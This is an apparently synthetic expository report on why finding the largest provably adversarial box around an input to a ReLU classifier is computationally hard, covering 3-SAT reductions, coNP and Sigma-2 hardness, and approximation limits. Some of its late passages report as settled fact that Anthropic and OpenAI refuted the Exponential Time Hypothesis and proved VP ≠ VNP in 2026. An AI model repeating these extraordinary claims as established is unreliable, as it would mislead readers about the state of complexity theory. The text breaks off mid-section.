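# Finding the Largest Adversarial Region of a Neural Network: Why It Is Hard and How It Is Approximated

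## What it means to find the largest adversarial region

An adversarial region of a neural network is a set of inputs close to some original input, where the network misclassifies every input in the set. Single misclassified inputs are easy to find. For example, an attacker can change the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice and cause an image classifier that had labeled it correctly to give a wrong label. Other inputs with the same wrong label often fill a volume around such an input. Finding the largest adversarial region means finding the largest such volume that has a simple description, such as a box, and proving that the network misclassifies every input inside it.

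The problem belongs to neural network verification, where researchers try to prove statements about every input in a region because they can't test infinitely many inputs one by one. No known method finds the largest adversarial region efficiently for every network, and there are good theoretical reasons to think none exists.

### Networks, adversarial inputs and the margin

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and computes one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The classifier has layers of hidden units between the input and the scores. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

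If we fix which units output zero, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so the scores are linear functions of x. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a polyhedron (a shape with flat sides), which is one linear piece of the network. A network with N hidden units has up to 2^N patterns, although many match no input.

The allowed perturbation set B contains every input that counts as close to an original input x₀, which the network classifies correctly. A common choice lets each coordinate change by at most ε, which makes B a box around x₀. The premise is that every input in B deserves the same label as x₀, so if the network gives one a different label, it has made a mistake, and that input is called adversarial. The adversarial set contains all the adversarial inputs in B, whatever its shape.

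It is convenient to fix one wrong class t as the target and to track a single number, the margin:

m(x) = (score of class t at x) − (highest score of any other class at x)

The margin is positive exactly where the network predicts t. With ten classes, the adversarial set is the union of nine parts, one for each possible target. Fixing the target excludes regions that span two wrong classes, but this loss is small and the condition becomes much simpler.

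### The formal problem

With these pieces the problem takes two lines:

maximise vol(R) over all regions R of a permitted shape,

subject to R ⊆ B and m(x) > 0 for every x in R.

A box R is a product of intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ], one for each coordinate, and its volume vol(R) is the product of the widths uᵢ − lᵢ.

Restricting the region's shape can make it much easier to describe. Without a restriction, the answer would be the largest connected part of the adversarial set, and describing it could take a separate list of inequalities for each of an enormous number of linear pieces. A box in n dimensions needs only 2n numbers. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2022) includes a restriction of this sort in its definitions. It defines a "provably robust adversarial example" as a large connected input region that one can formally prove to contain only adversarial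 examples. For changes in pixel brightness, it also requires the region to be convex, to stay within ε of the original image in every pixel, and to lie wholly in one target class.

The words "for every x in R" mean that every point in an adversarial region must be adversarial. In ordinary safety checking, one bad input is enough to make a region unsafe. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes VERAPAK, a verifier (a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region) that classes a box as unsafe if it contains at least one adversarial point. An unsafe box may therefore consist almost entirely of harmless points.

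### Why a region and not a single input

Standard attack algorithms are fast, but they return only one adversarial input. Dimitrov (2022) pointed out in *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* that they don't show that everything around that input is adversarial too. Dimitrov also called computing the full adversarial set infeasible. PARADE, the algorithm Dimitrov and colleagues built, instead searches for a region that is as large as possible and can still be proven adversarial.

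A region also yields stronger attacks on some defences. Randomized smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. An adversarial input in a thin sliver of the adversarial set does little harm to this defence, because most of the noisy copies land outside the sliver. Dimitrov and colleagues tested this by taking the middle of each certified box, moving it back within the allowed distance where necessary, and measuring how far around it the smoothed classifier kept the wrong label. Single attacks reached on average between 16% and 48% of that radius, depending on the network, across the five tested. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because the researchers chose the noise level that best suited their own method and used it for the others too, but the geometry would still lead one to expect the boxes to do better.

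Nearly all the sampled points in a region can be adversarial even when one part of the region contains few or none, which is a reason to require proof. The same researchers built 24 regions by sampling, in a space of three parameters for rotating, scaling and shearing a handwritten digit. On average, 95.5% of the sampled points in a region were adversarial. They then examined the corner of each region nearest to the original image, using a sub-box with sides a tenth as long. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of the points in that corner were adversarial, and in 9 of those 14, none were. With three parameters, the corner holds a thousandth of the region's volume, so it barely affects the average. An attacker would care most about this corner because it holds the smallest changes to the image. These results come from one network and one set of transformations.

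### An example: the diamond

A network with two inputs and four hidden units is enough to see the whole problem. Let the hidden units compute max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). The first pair adds up to |x₁| and the second pair to |x₂|. Give the target class the score 1 minus the sum of all four units, and give the only other class the constant score 0. The margin is then

m(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

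Suppose the original input is (1, 1), where the margin is −1 and the network is right, and each coordinate can change by up to 2. The allowed perturbation set is then the square from −1 to 3 in both coordinates. The adversarial set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| < 1, with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which fits inside that square.

The margin is linear on each of the four quadrants of the plane, so we can compute the diamond's area one quadrant at a time. Where both coordinates are positive, the margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂, and the adversarial points form a right triangle with two sides of length 1 and area 1/2. The other three quadrants contain mirror images of this triangle, so the diamond has area 2.

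The largest box inside it is [−1/2, 1/2] × [−1/2, 1/2], with area 1. A box with widths w₁ and w₂ always has a corner where |x₁| is at least w₁/2 and |x₂| is at least w₂/2. This corner must lie in the diamond, so w₁/2 + w₂/2 ≤ 1, or w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, and the product is 1 only when both equal 1. The largest box therefore covers half of the adversarial set.

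A few other boxes are worth having in mind.

| Box | Lowest margin in the box | Area | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1/4, 1/4] × [−1/4, 1/4] | 1/2 | 0.25 | adversarial, with room to grow |
| [−3/4, 3/4] × [−1/4, 1/4] | 0 | 0.75 | cannot grow, yet not the largest |
| [−1/2, 1/2] × [−1/2, 1/2] | 0 | 1 | the largest |
| [−0.6, 0.6] × [−0.6, 0.6] | −0.2 | 1.44 | not an adversarial region |

The long flat box of area 0.75 is inclusion-maximal because moving any of its sides outward would push a corner outside the diamond. An algorithm that only enlarges its current box would stop there and miss the box of area 1. The box of area 1.44 extends outside the diamond only in four small triangles at its corners. Its purity, the share of its volume that is adversarial, is about 94%.

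The corners of the largest box lie on the edge of the diamond, where the margin is exactly 0 and the two classes tie. The condition m(x) > 0 excludes those four points, so a box that satisfies it can have an area arbitrarily close to 1 but not equal to 1. Researchers usually avoid this problem by requiring the margin to be at least some small δ, which shrinks the best box here to area (1 − δ)². The difference does not matter here, so "the largest box" below means the one with its corners on the edge.

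### Checking, choosing and measuring

The two-line definition involves three tasks: checking whether a given region has a positive margin throughout, choosing a region of the greatest volume among all those that would pass this check, and measuring a region's volume.

All three are easy for the diamond because it is convex, so a box lies inside it whenever the box's four corners do. Adversarial sets are generally not convex, so a box can have all its corners in the set without lying entirely inside it. This happens with the set of points outside the diamond. The box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] has all four corners in that set, with margin −1, but its centre has margin 1 and is not in the set. Checking every corner also becomes impossible in high dimensions, since a box over the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit has 2^784 corners.

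Choosing the largest box was easy because a short argument about widths covered every box, but there is no such argument for a trained network. Computing a box's volume takes one multiplication per coordinate, but the volume of other shapes can be much harder to compute. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares certified regions by volume, and describes computing the volume of its own, less regular regions as highly nontrivial in high dimensions. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead uses a distance as an informal measure of size, because the exact volume of a polyhedron is too hard to compute from its corners or its inequalities.

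Volume is also very sensitive to side length when there are many coordinates. Shortening every side of a 784-dimensional box by 10% reduces its volume by a factor of about 10^36. For digital images, researchers often count the distinct images a box contains instead of measuring its volume. If each of the 784 pixels can take five brightness levels, the box contains 5^784, or roughly 10^548, images. Numbers this large are normal in the field and mean little on their own.

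### How hard is hard?

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Problems in P count as efficiently solvable.

Lance Fortnow's primer in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives an example of a problem that is probably not in P: finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster way. But checking a given list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short, easily checked proof, such as this list.

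A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short proofs. "Does every group of 300 users include two people who are not friends?" is a coNP question, since a single group of 300 mutual friends refutes it. Checking an adversarial region follows the same pattern, because one correctly classified input refutes the claim that the region contains none. Writing down that input might take too many digits, so Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses a short proof that records whether each hidden unit is on or off and which output condition fails. Linear programming, which is in P, then confirms that some input fits the record.

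Sigma-2 contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that all cases satisfy a condition?" An example is whether Facebook could delete 20 accounts so that no group of 300 mutual friends remains. A list of the 20 accounts is not an easily checked proof, because confirming that they suffice is itself a coNP question. Choosing a region has the same form: is there a box of volume at least V in which every input has a positive margin? If the box's corners must lie on a finite grid, this question is certainly in Sigma-2, because one can guess the box and multiply its widths to get the volume, which leaves only the coNP check that every margin is positive. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows more generally that, for ReLU networks, the order of "there is" and "for all" in a property determines a complexity class that contains it, as long as the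 conditions are linear and concern the network's inputs.

#P is about counting. How many groups of 300 mutual friends are there? An exact count obviously reveals whether there is at least one, so counting is no easier than deciding. It is probably a great deal harder: with instant answers to counting questions, an efficient algorithm could settle every question in Sigma-2. Computing a volume is a continuous relative of counting, which is how #P enters the subject.

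A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Accepting an approximate answer, such as a region half as large as the largest, sometimes makes a problem easier. Sometimes the approximation is as hard as the exact problem, which researchers call hardness of approximation. In the friends problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a group even one percent as large as the largest unless P equals NP.

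These hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. If P did equal NP, coNP and Sigma-2 would also equal P. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had long regarded this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Fortnow, writing a few days later, did not expect to live to see P ≠ NP proved, "by man or machine". He also noted that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. Hardness results describe the worst network of a given size, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze.

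### Safe regions and adversarial regions

Far more researchers have worked on the opposite problem, finding the largest region that surrounds an input and contains no adversarial inputs. This report uses their work as evidence because the two problems have the same core mathematics.

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) stated the safe version formally in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*. They place a box around a correctly classified input x, extending εⱼ in each direction along coordinate j, and maximise the product of the εⱼ. In practice they maximise the sum of the logarithms, which is numerically more stable. Everywhere in the box, the score of the correct class c must exceed each other score by at least a small δ. If the box is instead centred on an adversarial input and c is replaced with a wrong class t, the constraint becomes a positive margin for t. The same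 formula works in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether the label is correct.

The complexity results also apply to both kinds of region. In Wurm's 2024 definition of classification robustness, the class j that every nearby input should receive is given as part of the problem. If j is the correct class, the problem is to decide whether a neighbourhood is safe, and if j is a wrong class, whether it is adversarial. A theorem about the general problem covers both cases. Dimitrov and colleagues also switched from safe to adversarial regions in practice, by adapting the method of Liu and colleagues to adversarial boxes. On a network for handwritten digits, the adapted method produced a region in 76 of 84 possible cases.

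Proofs and algorithms therefore carry over from safe regions to adversarial ones, but measured sizes do not. Developers train networks to be correct near their data, so there is no reason to expect safe and adversarial regions around the same image to have similar volumes. A safe region is also naturally centred on the original input, whereas an adversarial region could be anywhere in the allowed perturbation set and has to be found first. If an attack returns the point (1/2, 0) in the diamond, for example, the largest adversarial box centred there has area 1/4, a quarter of the area of the largest box centred on the origin.

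## Why checking one candidate region is already hard

Suppose someone claims that the network misclassifies every point in a given box. One correctly classified point would refute the claim, but confirming it requires proving that no such point exists.

A verifier normally searches a box of inputs for one that breaks a safety rule. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) adds a search for an input that obeys the rule. If a complete verifier (one that always reaches a decision) finds no such input, every input in the box breaks the rule. Checking a candidate region is therefore as hard as a complete search for one input that obeys the rule. For ReLU networks, that search is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem.

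### From a logic formula to a network

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over variables that can be true or false. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. It is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it efficiently in general unless P equals NP.

A reduction translates each formula into a network and a box, so that the box is adversarial throughout exactly when no choice satisfies the formula. Anyone who could check boxes efficiently could then solve 3-SAT efficiently too. Katz and colleagues published a construction of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a verifier of the same name. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found mistakes in it and repaired them. They illustrate the construction with this formula:

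(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If we assume for now that no other values can occur, the network needs three small building blocks, called gadgets.

The network computes negation as 1 − x, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. For "or", it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), where a, b and c are the three parts of the clause. The result is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if exactly one is 1, and the ReLU keeps it at 1 if two or three are 1. For "and", the network adds up the results of the clauses. With three clauses, the total is 3 exactly when all of them hold.

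Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and this breaks the construction. If every input is 1/2, the negations are also 1/2, so the three parts of each clause add up to 3/2 and every "or" gadget outputs 1. This happens even for 3-SAT formulas that no choice satisfies. The network therefore needs a fourth gadget that forces each input to be 0 or 1.

The gadget in *Reluplex* computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that it accepts every input from 0 to 1, although it was supposed to accept only those within ε of 0 or 1. At x = 2ε, for example, both terms are 0. They replaced it with max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. They also note that a later, extended version of the *Reluplex* paper contains a different repair.

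All these gadgets fit into one hidden layer with a single output. If we flip the sign of the output that Sälzer and Lange use and add a constant, it becomes a margin on the box where every input runs from 0 to 1:

m(x) = Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) + Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ(x))

Here sⱼ(x) is the sum of the three parts of clause j, such as (1 − x₀) + x₁ + (1 − x₂) for the second clause. The first sum in the margin measures how far the inputs are from 0 or 1. The second adds a penalty for each clause whose sⱼ(x) is too small. Neither sum can be negative, so the margin is 0 exactly where all inputs are 0 or 1 and every clause holds. For n variables and k clauses, the network has 2n + k hidden units, so the example has 11.

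| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Distance from 0 or 1 | Clause penalty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, from the first clause | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1, from the second clause | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row sets X₁ and X₂ to true and the other two variables to false, which satisfies the formula. The margin there is 0, so the box is not an adversarial region.

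The hardness doesn't depend on the tie between two classes. Suppose no choice satisfies the formula, and each clause contains three different variables. If we round each input of any point in the box to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, the rounded point must violate some clause. Before rounding, the three parts of that clause were equal to the distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ by which its inputs moved, so its penalty was at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃). The first sum in the margin was at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃, so together they contribute at least 1 to the margin.

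The lowest margin in the box is therefore 0 if the formula has a solution and at least 1 if it has none. Subtracting 1/2 from the target class's score changes these values to −1/2 and at least 1/2, which removes the tie at 0. Even estimating the lowest margin with an error below 1/2 is hard in the worst case, because the estimate would be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

This makes the check coNP-hard. It is also in coNP, because Wurm's short record of which hidden units are on can serve as proof that a counterexample exists. *Reluplex* had proposed using the counterexample itself as the proof, but did not show that it could be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange also closed that gap, using the fact that a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of moderate length. So whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does, and the check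 is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks only four units wide, and notes that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN solve this problem.

### How far the hardness reaches

Researchers have tried many ordinary restrictions to rule out the peculiar network built from a formula, but most of them don't help.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the search stays NP-hard even when all weights and constants come from a set of one negative number, zero and one positive number, such as −1, 0 and 1. It also stays NP-hard when no unit has more than two inputs with non-zero weights. These networks have more layers than the one above, but nothing about them would be unusual in a real application.

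Verification is also hard on regions other than the cube from 0 to 1, whose corners match the true-or-false choices. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output for every set of inputs that contains an open set, which covers any region with some volume, however small. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the ReLU layer and not in the region. Networks that add no constants illustrate why shrinking the region does not help. Halving the input of such a network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding suitable constants moves this behaviour from the origin to any other point.

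Changing the definition of robustness doesn't make checking a region much easier. Wurm compared classification robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same near an input, with standard robustness, which requires the scores to change by less than some δ, and Lipschitz robustness, which requires them to change by at most a constant times the distance moved. All three belong to coNP if distance means the largest change in any coordinate or the sum of the changes. The cube in the 3-SAT construction contains exactly the points within 1/2 of its centre in every coordinate, so the construction is an instance of classification robustness. Wurm also gave efficient translations between classification and standard robustness in both directions, so both problems are coNP-complete.

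With Euclidean distance, the region is a ball. Another of Wurm's translations shows that checking a ball is at least as hard, but the argument for membership in coNP no longer applies because the constraints are not linear. All these results assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. For networks that run in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic, Wurm's 2026 paper cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete if the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains both coNP and Sigma-2.

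### Do few inputs or few layers help?

The 3-SAT construction needs one input for every variable, so it doesn't show that checking a region is hard for networks with only two or three inputs. Such cases do occur. For example, the regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits that Dimitrov and colleagues studied have only three parameters.

When the network has few inputs, the obvious method is to go through its linear pieces one at a time. On each piece the margin comes from linear functions, so a linear program can find the margin's lowest value on the part of the piece inside the box. If that value is positive on every piece, the box is adversarial.

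The computing time depends on the number of pieces. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. A layer of 100 units cuts three-dimensional space into at most 166,751 pieces, and a computer can solve that many small linear programs. But a second layer of 100 units can cut each piece again in the same way, which raises the limit to about 28 billion. With five such layers, the limit is about 10^26.

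A network with d inputs, l layers (l − 1 hidden layers and the output layer) and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((l−1)d) pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed how to list all the pieces and check a region in about that much time, multiplied by a fixed power of the problem size. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that just counting the pieces is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer.

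This running time is polynomial if both d and l are fixed, but d is in the exponent of n. An algorithm whose running time is a function of d alone multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size would be much better. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has such an algorithm. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, a running time of 2^d × n² is about a billion steps, while n^d is 10^30.

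Froese, Grillo and Skutella had found an algorithm for the related problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. Its running time grows like (d + 1)^d multiplied by a fixed power of the layer's size, where d is the number of inputs. This gave some reason to hope for a similar algorithm for verification. Whether one existed was an open problem until Froese and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network with l layers has a positive output anywhere is W[l−1]-hard in d.

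A problem is W[1]-hard in a parameter k if it is at least as hard as finding k people in a network who are all friends with each other. Researchers believe no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for that problem. W[2], W[3] and so on are larger classes that probably contain even harder problems. So two layers are enough to make a fixed-parameter algorithm unlikely, and each extra layer moves the problem up at least one class in this sequence.

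The proof starts from a version of the friends problem in which the people are divided into k groups, and the question is whether we can pick one person from each group so that all those picked are friends with each other. The network can have only about k inputs, however many people there are, so each group gets one input and each person gets a whole number as a code. The codes are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The sum of two inputs then identifies a pair of people, and the network can test whether they are friends from that sum alone.

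Froese and colleagues built a two-layer network whose highest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable selection exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. We can set a threshold 1/2 below the first value and define the margin as the threshold minus the output. The margin is then positive everywhere exactly when no suitable selection exists, so checking whether it is positive throughout a large enough box solves the friends problem.

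The check also stays hard when the number of inputs is small but the network gets deeper. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, because depth can fold the input. The function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it k times gives 2^k linear pieces, one for each way of setting k variables to true or false, so a single input can encode all k variables.

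### The assumptions behind the hardness results

In September 2026, Froese and colleagues went further and showed that listing the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. For a fixed number of layers, any algorithm would then need time n^(cd) for some constant c > 0, so the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. The hypothesis holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. A much faster check would give a much faster way to find friends, and therefore a faster way to solve 3-SAT than the hypothesis allows.

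The hypothesis turned out to be false. Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs of this in late October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one a month later. Listing the pieces could still be essentially optimal, but without the hypothesis, nobody has an argument for this that rests on a credible assumption.

Little has changed for anyone who wants to check a region. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size. The new proofs also don't provide a faster way to check networks, because the reasoning only establishes that a fast way to check networks would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

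The other hardness results would still hold if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false. A running time such as 2^√n is less than exponential but grows faster than any fixed power of n, so 3-SAT could have an algorithm that fast even if P is not equal to NP. The hypothesis also implies that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms, but its failure would not imply that they have them. Researchers would only have one less reason to believe that no such algorithms exist.

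### When the check is easy

A box that lies inside one linear piece is easy to check, because each score is a linear function of the input there, and so is the target class's lead over any other class. The lead is lowest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. For other flat-sided regions inside one piece, linear programming can find the lowest lead.

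Stargalla and colleagues illustrate the steps with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. They take the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. Following this pattern through the layers shows that its piece is defined by x > 0 and y > x, and that the output there is −x. If the margin is the negative of the output, it equals x on this piece. The box [1, 2] × [3, 4] lies inside the piece, since x is at least 1 and y − x is at least 3 − 2 = 1. The lowest margin in the box is 1, so the box is adversarial, and no other piece has to be checked.

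The same idea works for a box in which only a few hidden units switch between on and off. With k such units, there are at most 2^k patterns to try, each with its own linear program. More generally, Sälzer and Lange state that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Wurm shows that networks without nonlinear units are easy to verify under all the definitions of robustness above, again with distance measured by the largest change or the sum of the changes.

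However, a box inside one piece can be tiny compared with the largest adversarial box. In the diamond example, the largest box within a single quadrant has area 1/4, while the largest box overall has area 1. With n inputs and the margin 1 − |x₁| − … − |xₙ|, the largest box overall has sides of 2/n, and the largest within a single piece has sides of 1/n. The box within one piece therefore has only 1/2^n of the volume, or about 10^−236 for an image with 784 pixels.

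### Worst cases and trained networks

These results all concern worst-case networks, and a network with a huge number of linear pieces can still be easy to check. The generalised diamond has 2^n pieces, but we can find its lowest margin on any box in n steps by taking the endpoint of each interval farther from zero.

The hard networks may depend on exact weights that training, which involves a lot of randomness, might never produce. In the 3-SAT construction above, the gap between the two answers stays at 1 however long the formula is, while the number of weights keeps growing. Small random errors in all the weights could therefore add up to more than the gap.

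*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this idea mathematically. It starts with formulas of m clauses in which either some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The paper turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer whose highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. The highest outputs in the two cases therefore differ by at least m/30, a gap that grows with the number of clauses.

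Next, Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and constant. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but more slowly than the gap. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for the formulas in the proof. An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm, which almost nobody expects to be possible.

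The result rules out one explanation for why trained networks might be easy to check, but it leaves others open. An opponent still picks the starting network, and training may favour weights with helpful structure that independent noise doesn't have. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check.

Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current tools can often handle practical instances of other NP-complete problems, such as satisfiability and mixed-integer programming. This is fairly encouraging, since some network verifiers use the same techniques. Soltanalian notes that verification competitions show steady progress, but also that difficulty varies widely between benchmarks.

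## Why choosing the best region is harder than checking one

Even deciding whether a network has any adversarial region, let alone finding the largest, is hard in the worst case.

The margin is continuous in the input, so if it is positive at one point, it is also positive at every point close enough. Every adversarial input therefore belongs to some small adversarial box. An input on the edge of the allowed perturbation set can serve as a corner of the box. The largest adversarial box has positive volume exactly when at least one adversarial input exists, so any algorithm that finds the largest box also determines whether an adversarial input exists.

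The 3-SAT network from the previous section shows why nobody expects an efficient algorithm for finding the largest adversarial region. Its lowest margin is 0 if the formula has a solution and at least 1 otherwise. We define a new margin as 1/2 minus the old one, which is positive somewhere in the cube exactly when the formula has a solution. In the example with four variables, we take the centre (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) as the original input, where the new margin is −3/2, and let each coordinate change by up to 1/2. The solution (0, 1, 1, 0) has margin 1/2. If every coordinate moves at most 1/27 away from it, the distance term rises by at most 4/27 and the three clause penalties by at most 3/27 each. The margin is then still at least 1/54, so a box with sides of 1/27 in that corner is adversarial. If the formula had no solution, the cube would contain no adversarial input.

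Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial input exists is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, with or without a fixed target class. They assume inputs of finite precision, such as digital images. The volume argument needs real-valued inputs, which the 3-SAT network handles.

Finding an approximately largest box is also hard. Suppose an efficient algorithm always returned a box with at least a millionth of the largest possible volume. If any adversarial input existed, the centre of that box would be adversarial. We could therefore determine whether one exists by running the network once on the centre, and so solve 3-SAT efficiently. The same argument works for 10^1000 or any other factor, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P equals NP. Froese and colleagues similarly proved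 that the highest output of a ReLU network is NP-hard to approximate within any multiplicative factor.

### Starting from a known adversarial input

Practical methods start their search for a large region from an adversarial input found by an attack, and attacks are very effective. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven standard attacks with the exact distance to the nearest differently classified input, on small networks for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The pool overestimated this distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

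Once we have an adversarial input, we can easily find a small adversarial region around it. If the margin at that input is 1 and can fall by at most 100 per unit of movement, every input within a distance of less than 1/100 is adversarial too. This region has positive volume, so the argument about zero volume no longer applies. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper limit on how fast the margin can fall, though this limit is usually much too high.

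The remaining problem is choosing how far to extend the box in each direction. An image with 784 pixels has 1,568 directions, and extending the box in one often leaves less room in others, as in the diamond. Choosing these distances is the "there is" part of a Sigma-2 question, and a verifier handles only the "for all" part.

A perfect verifier might be enough if we could find the best box with a moderate number of calls to it. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) explains when fast calls are enough, using the example of SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logic formula has a solution. Some problems become easy if every call to the solver is fast. Others stay intractable even if every call takes a single step, and finding the largest region is one of these, at least for some kinds of region.

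### When only the choice is hard

A geometry problem shows how choosing can be harder than checking. Suppose p points lie in an n-dimensional unit cube, and we want the largest-volume box that contains none of them. Checking a box is easy, because we only have to compare each point with the box's sides. But Dumitrescu and Jiang (2009), in *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points*, report a proof by Backer and Keil that finding the largest box is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow. *Big Holes in Big Data* (2017) credits Eckstein with a proof that starts from the problem of finding the largest group of mutual friends.

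The largest empty box can't grow in any direction without taking in a point, so we could find it by listing every box with this property (the inclusion-maximal boxes) and comparing their volumes. However, Dumitrescu and Jiang show that for p points in a fixed number of dimensions n, there can be on the order of p^n such boxes.

A ReLU network can reproduce this problem. Let the margin be the distance from x to the nearest of the p points, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. ReLUs can compute absolute values, maxima and minima, so a network of moderate size can have exactly this margin. The margin is 0 at the p points and positive everywhere else, so the adversarial boxes are the same as the empty ones. Choosing the largest adversarial box is therefore NP-hard, even for networks where checking a given box is fast. This conclusion is inferred from the geometric result, which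 is not about networks.

A rough answer is easy to find here, unlike in the argument about zero volume. Cutting the cube through every point along one coordinate makes at most p + 1 slabs, so the largest has at least 1/(p + 1) of the cube's volume. Dumitrescu and Jiang also give an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the largest volume, but it is practical only in a few dimensions. For ten dimensions and an error of 10%, one factor in the bound on its running time is about 10^43. An efficient exact algorithm for few dimensions also looks unlikely, because *Faster Algorithms for Largest Empty Rectangles and Boxes* (2021) cites a proof by Giannopoulos and colleagues that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of dimensions.

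### Subcubes and sufficient reasons

For ReLU networks in general, choosing the best region can be harder than any problem in NP, assuming that Sigma-2 is larger than NP. The basic proof uses Boolean inputs, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Fixing some coordinates of such an input and letting the other k vary gives a subcube of 2^k points, the Boolean counterpart of a box.

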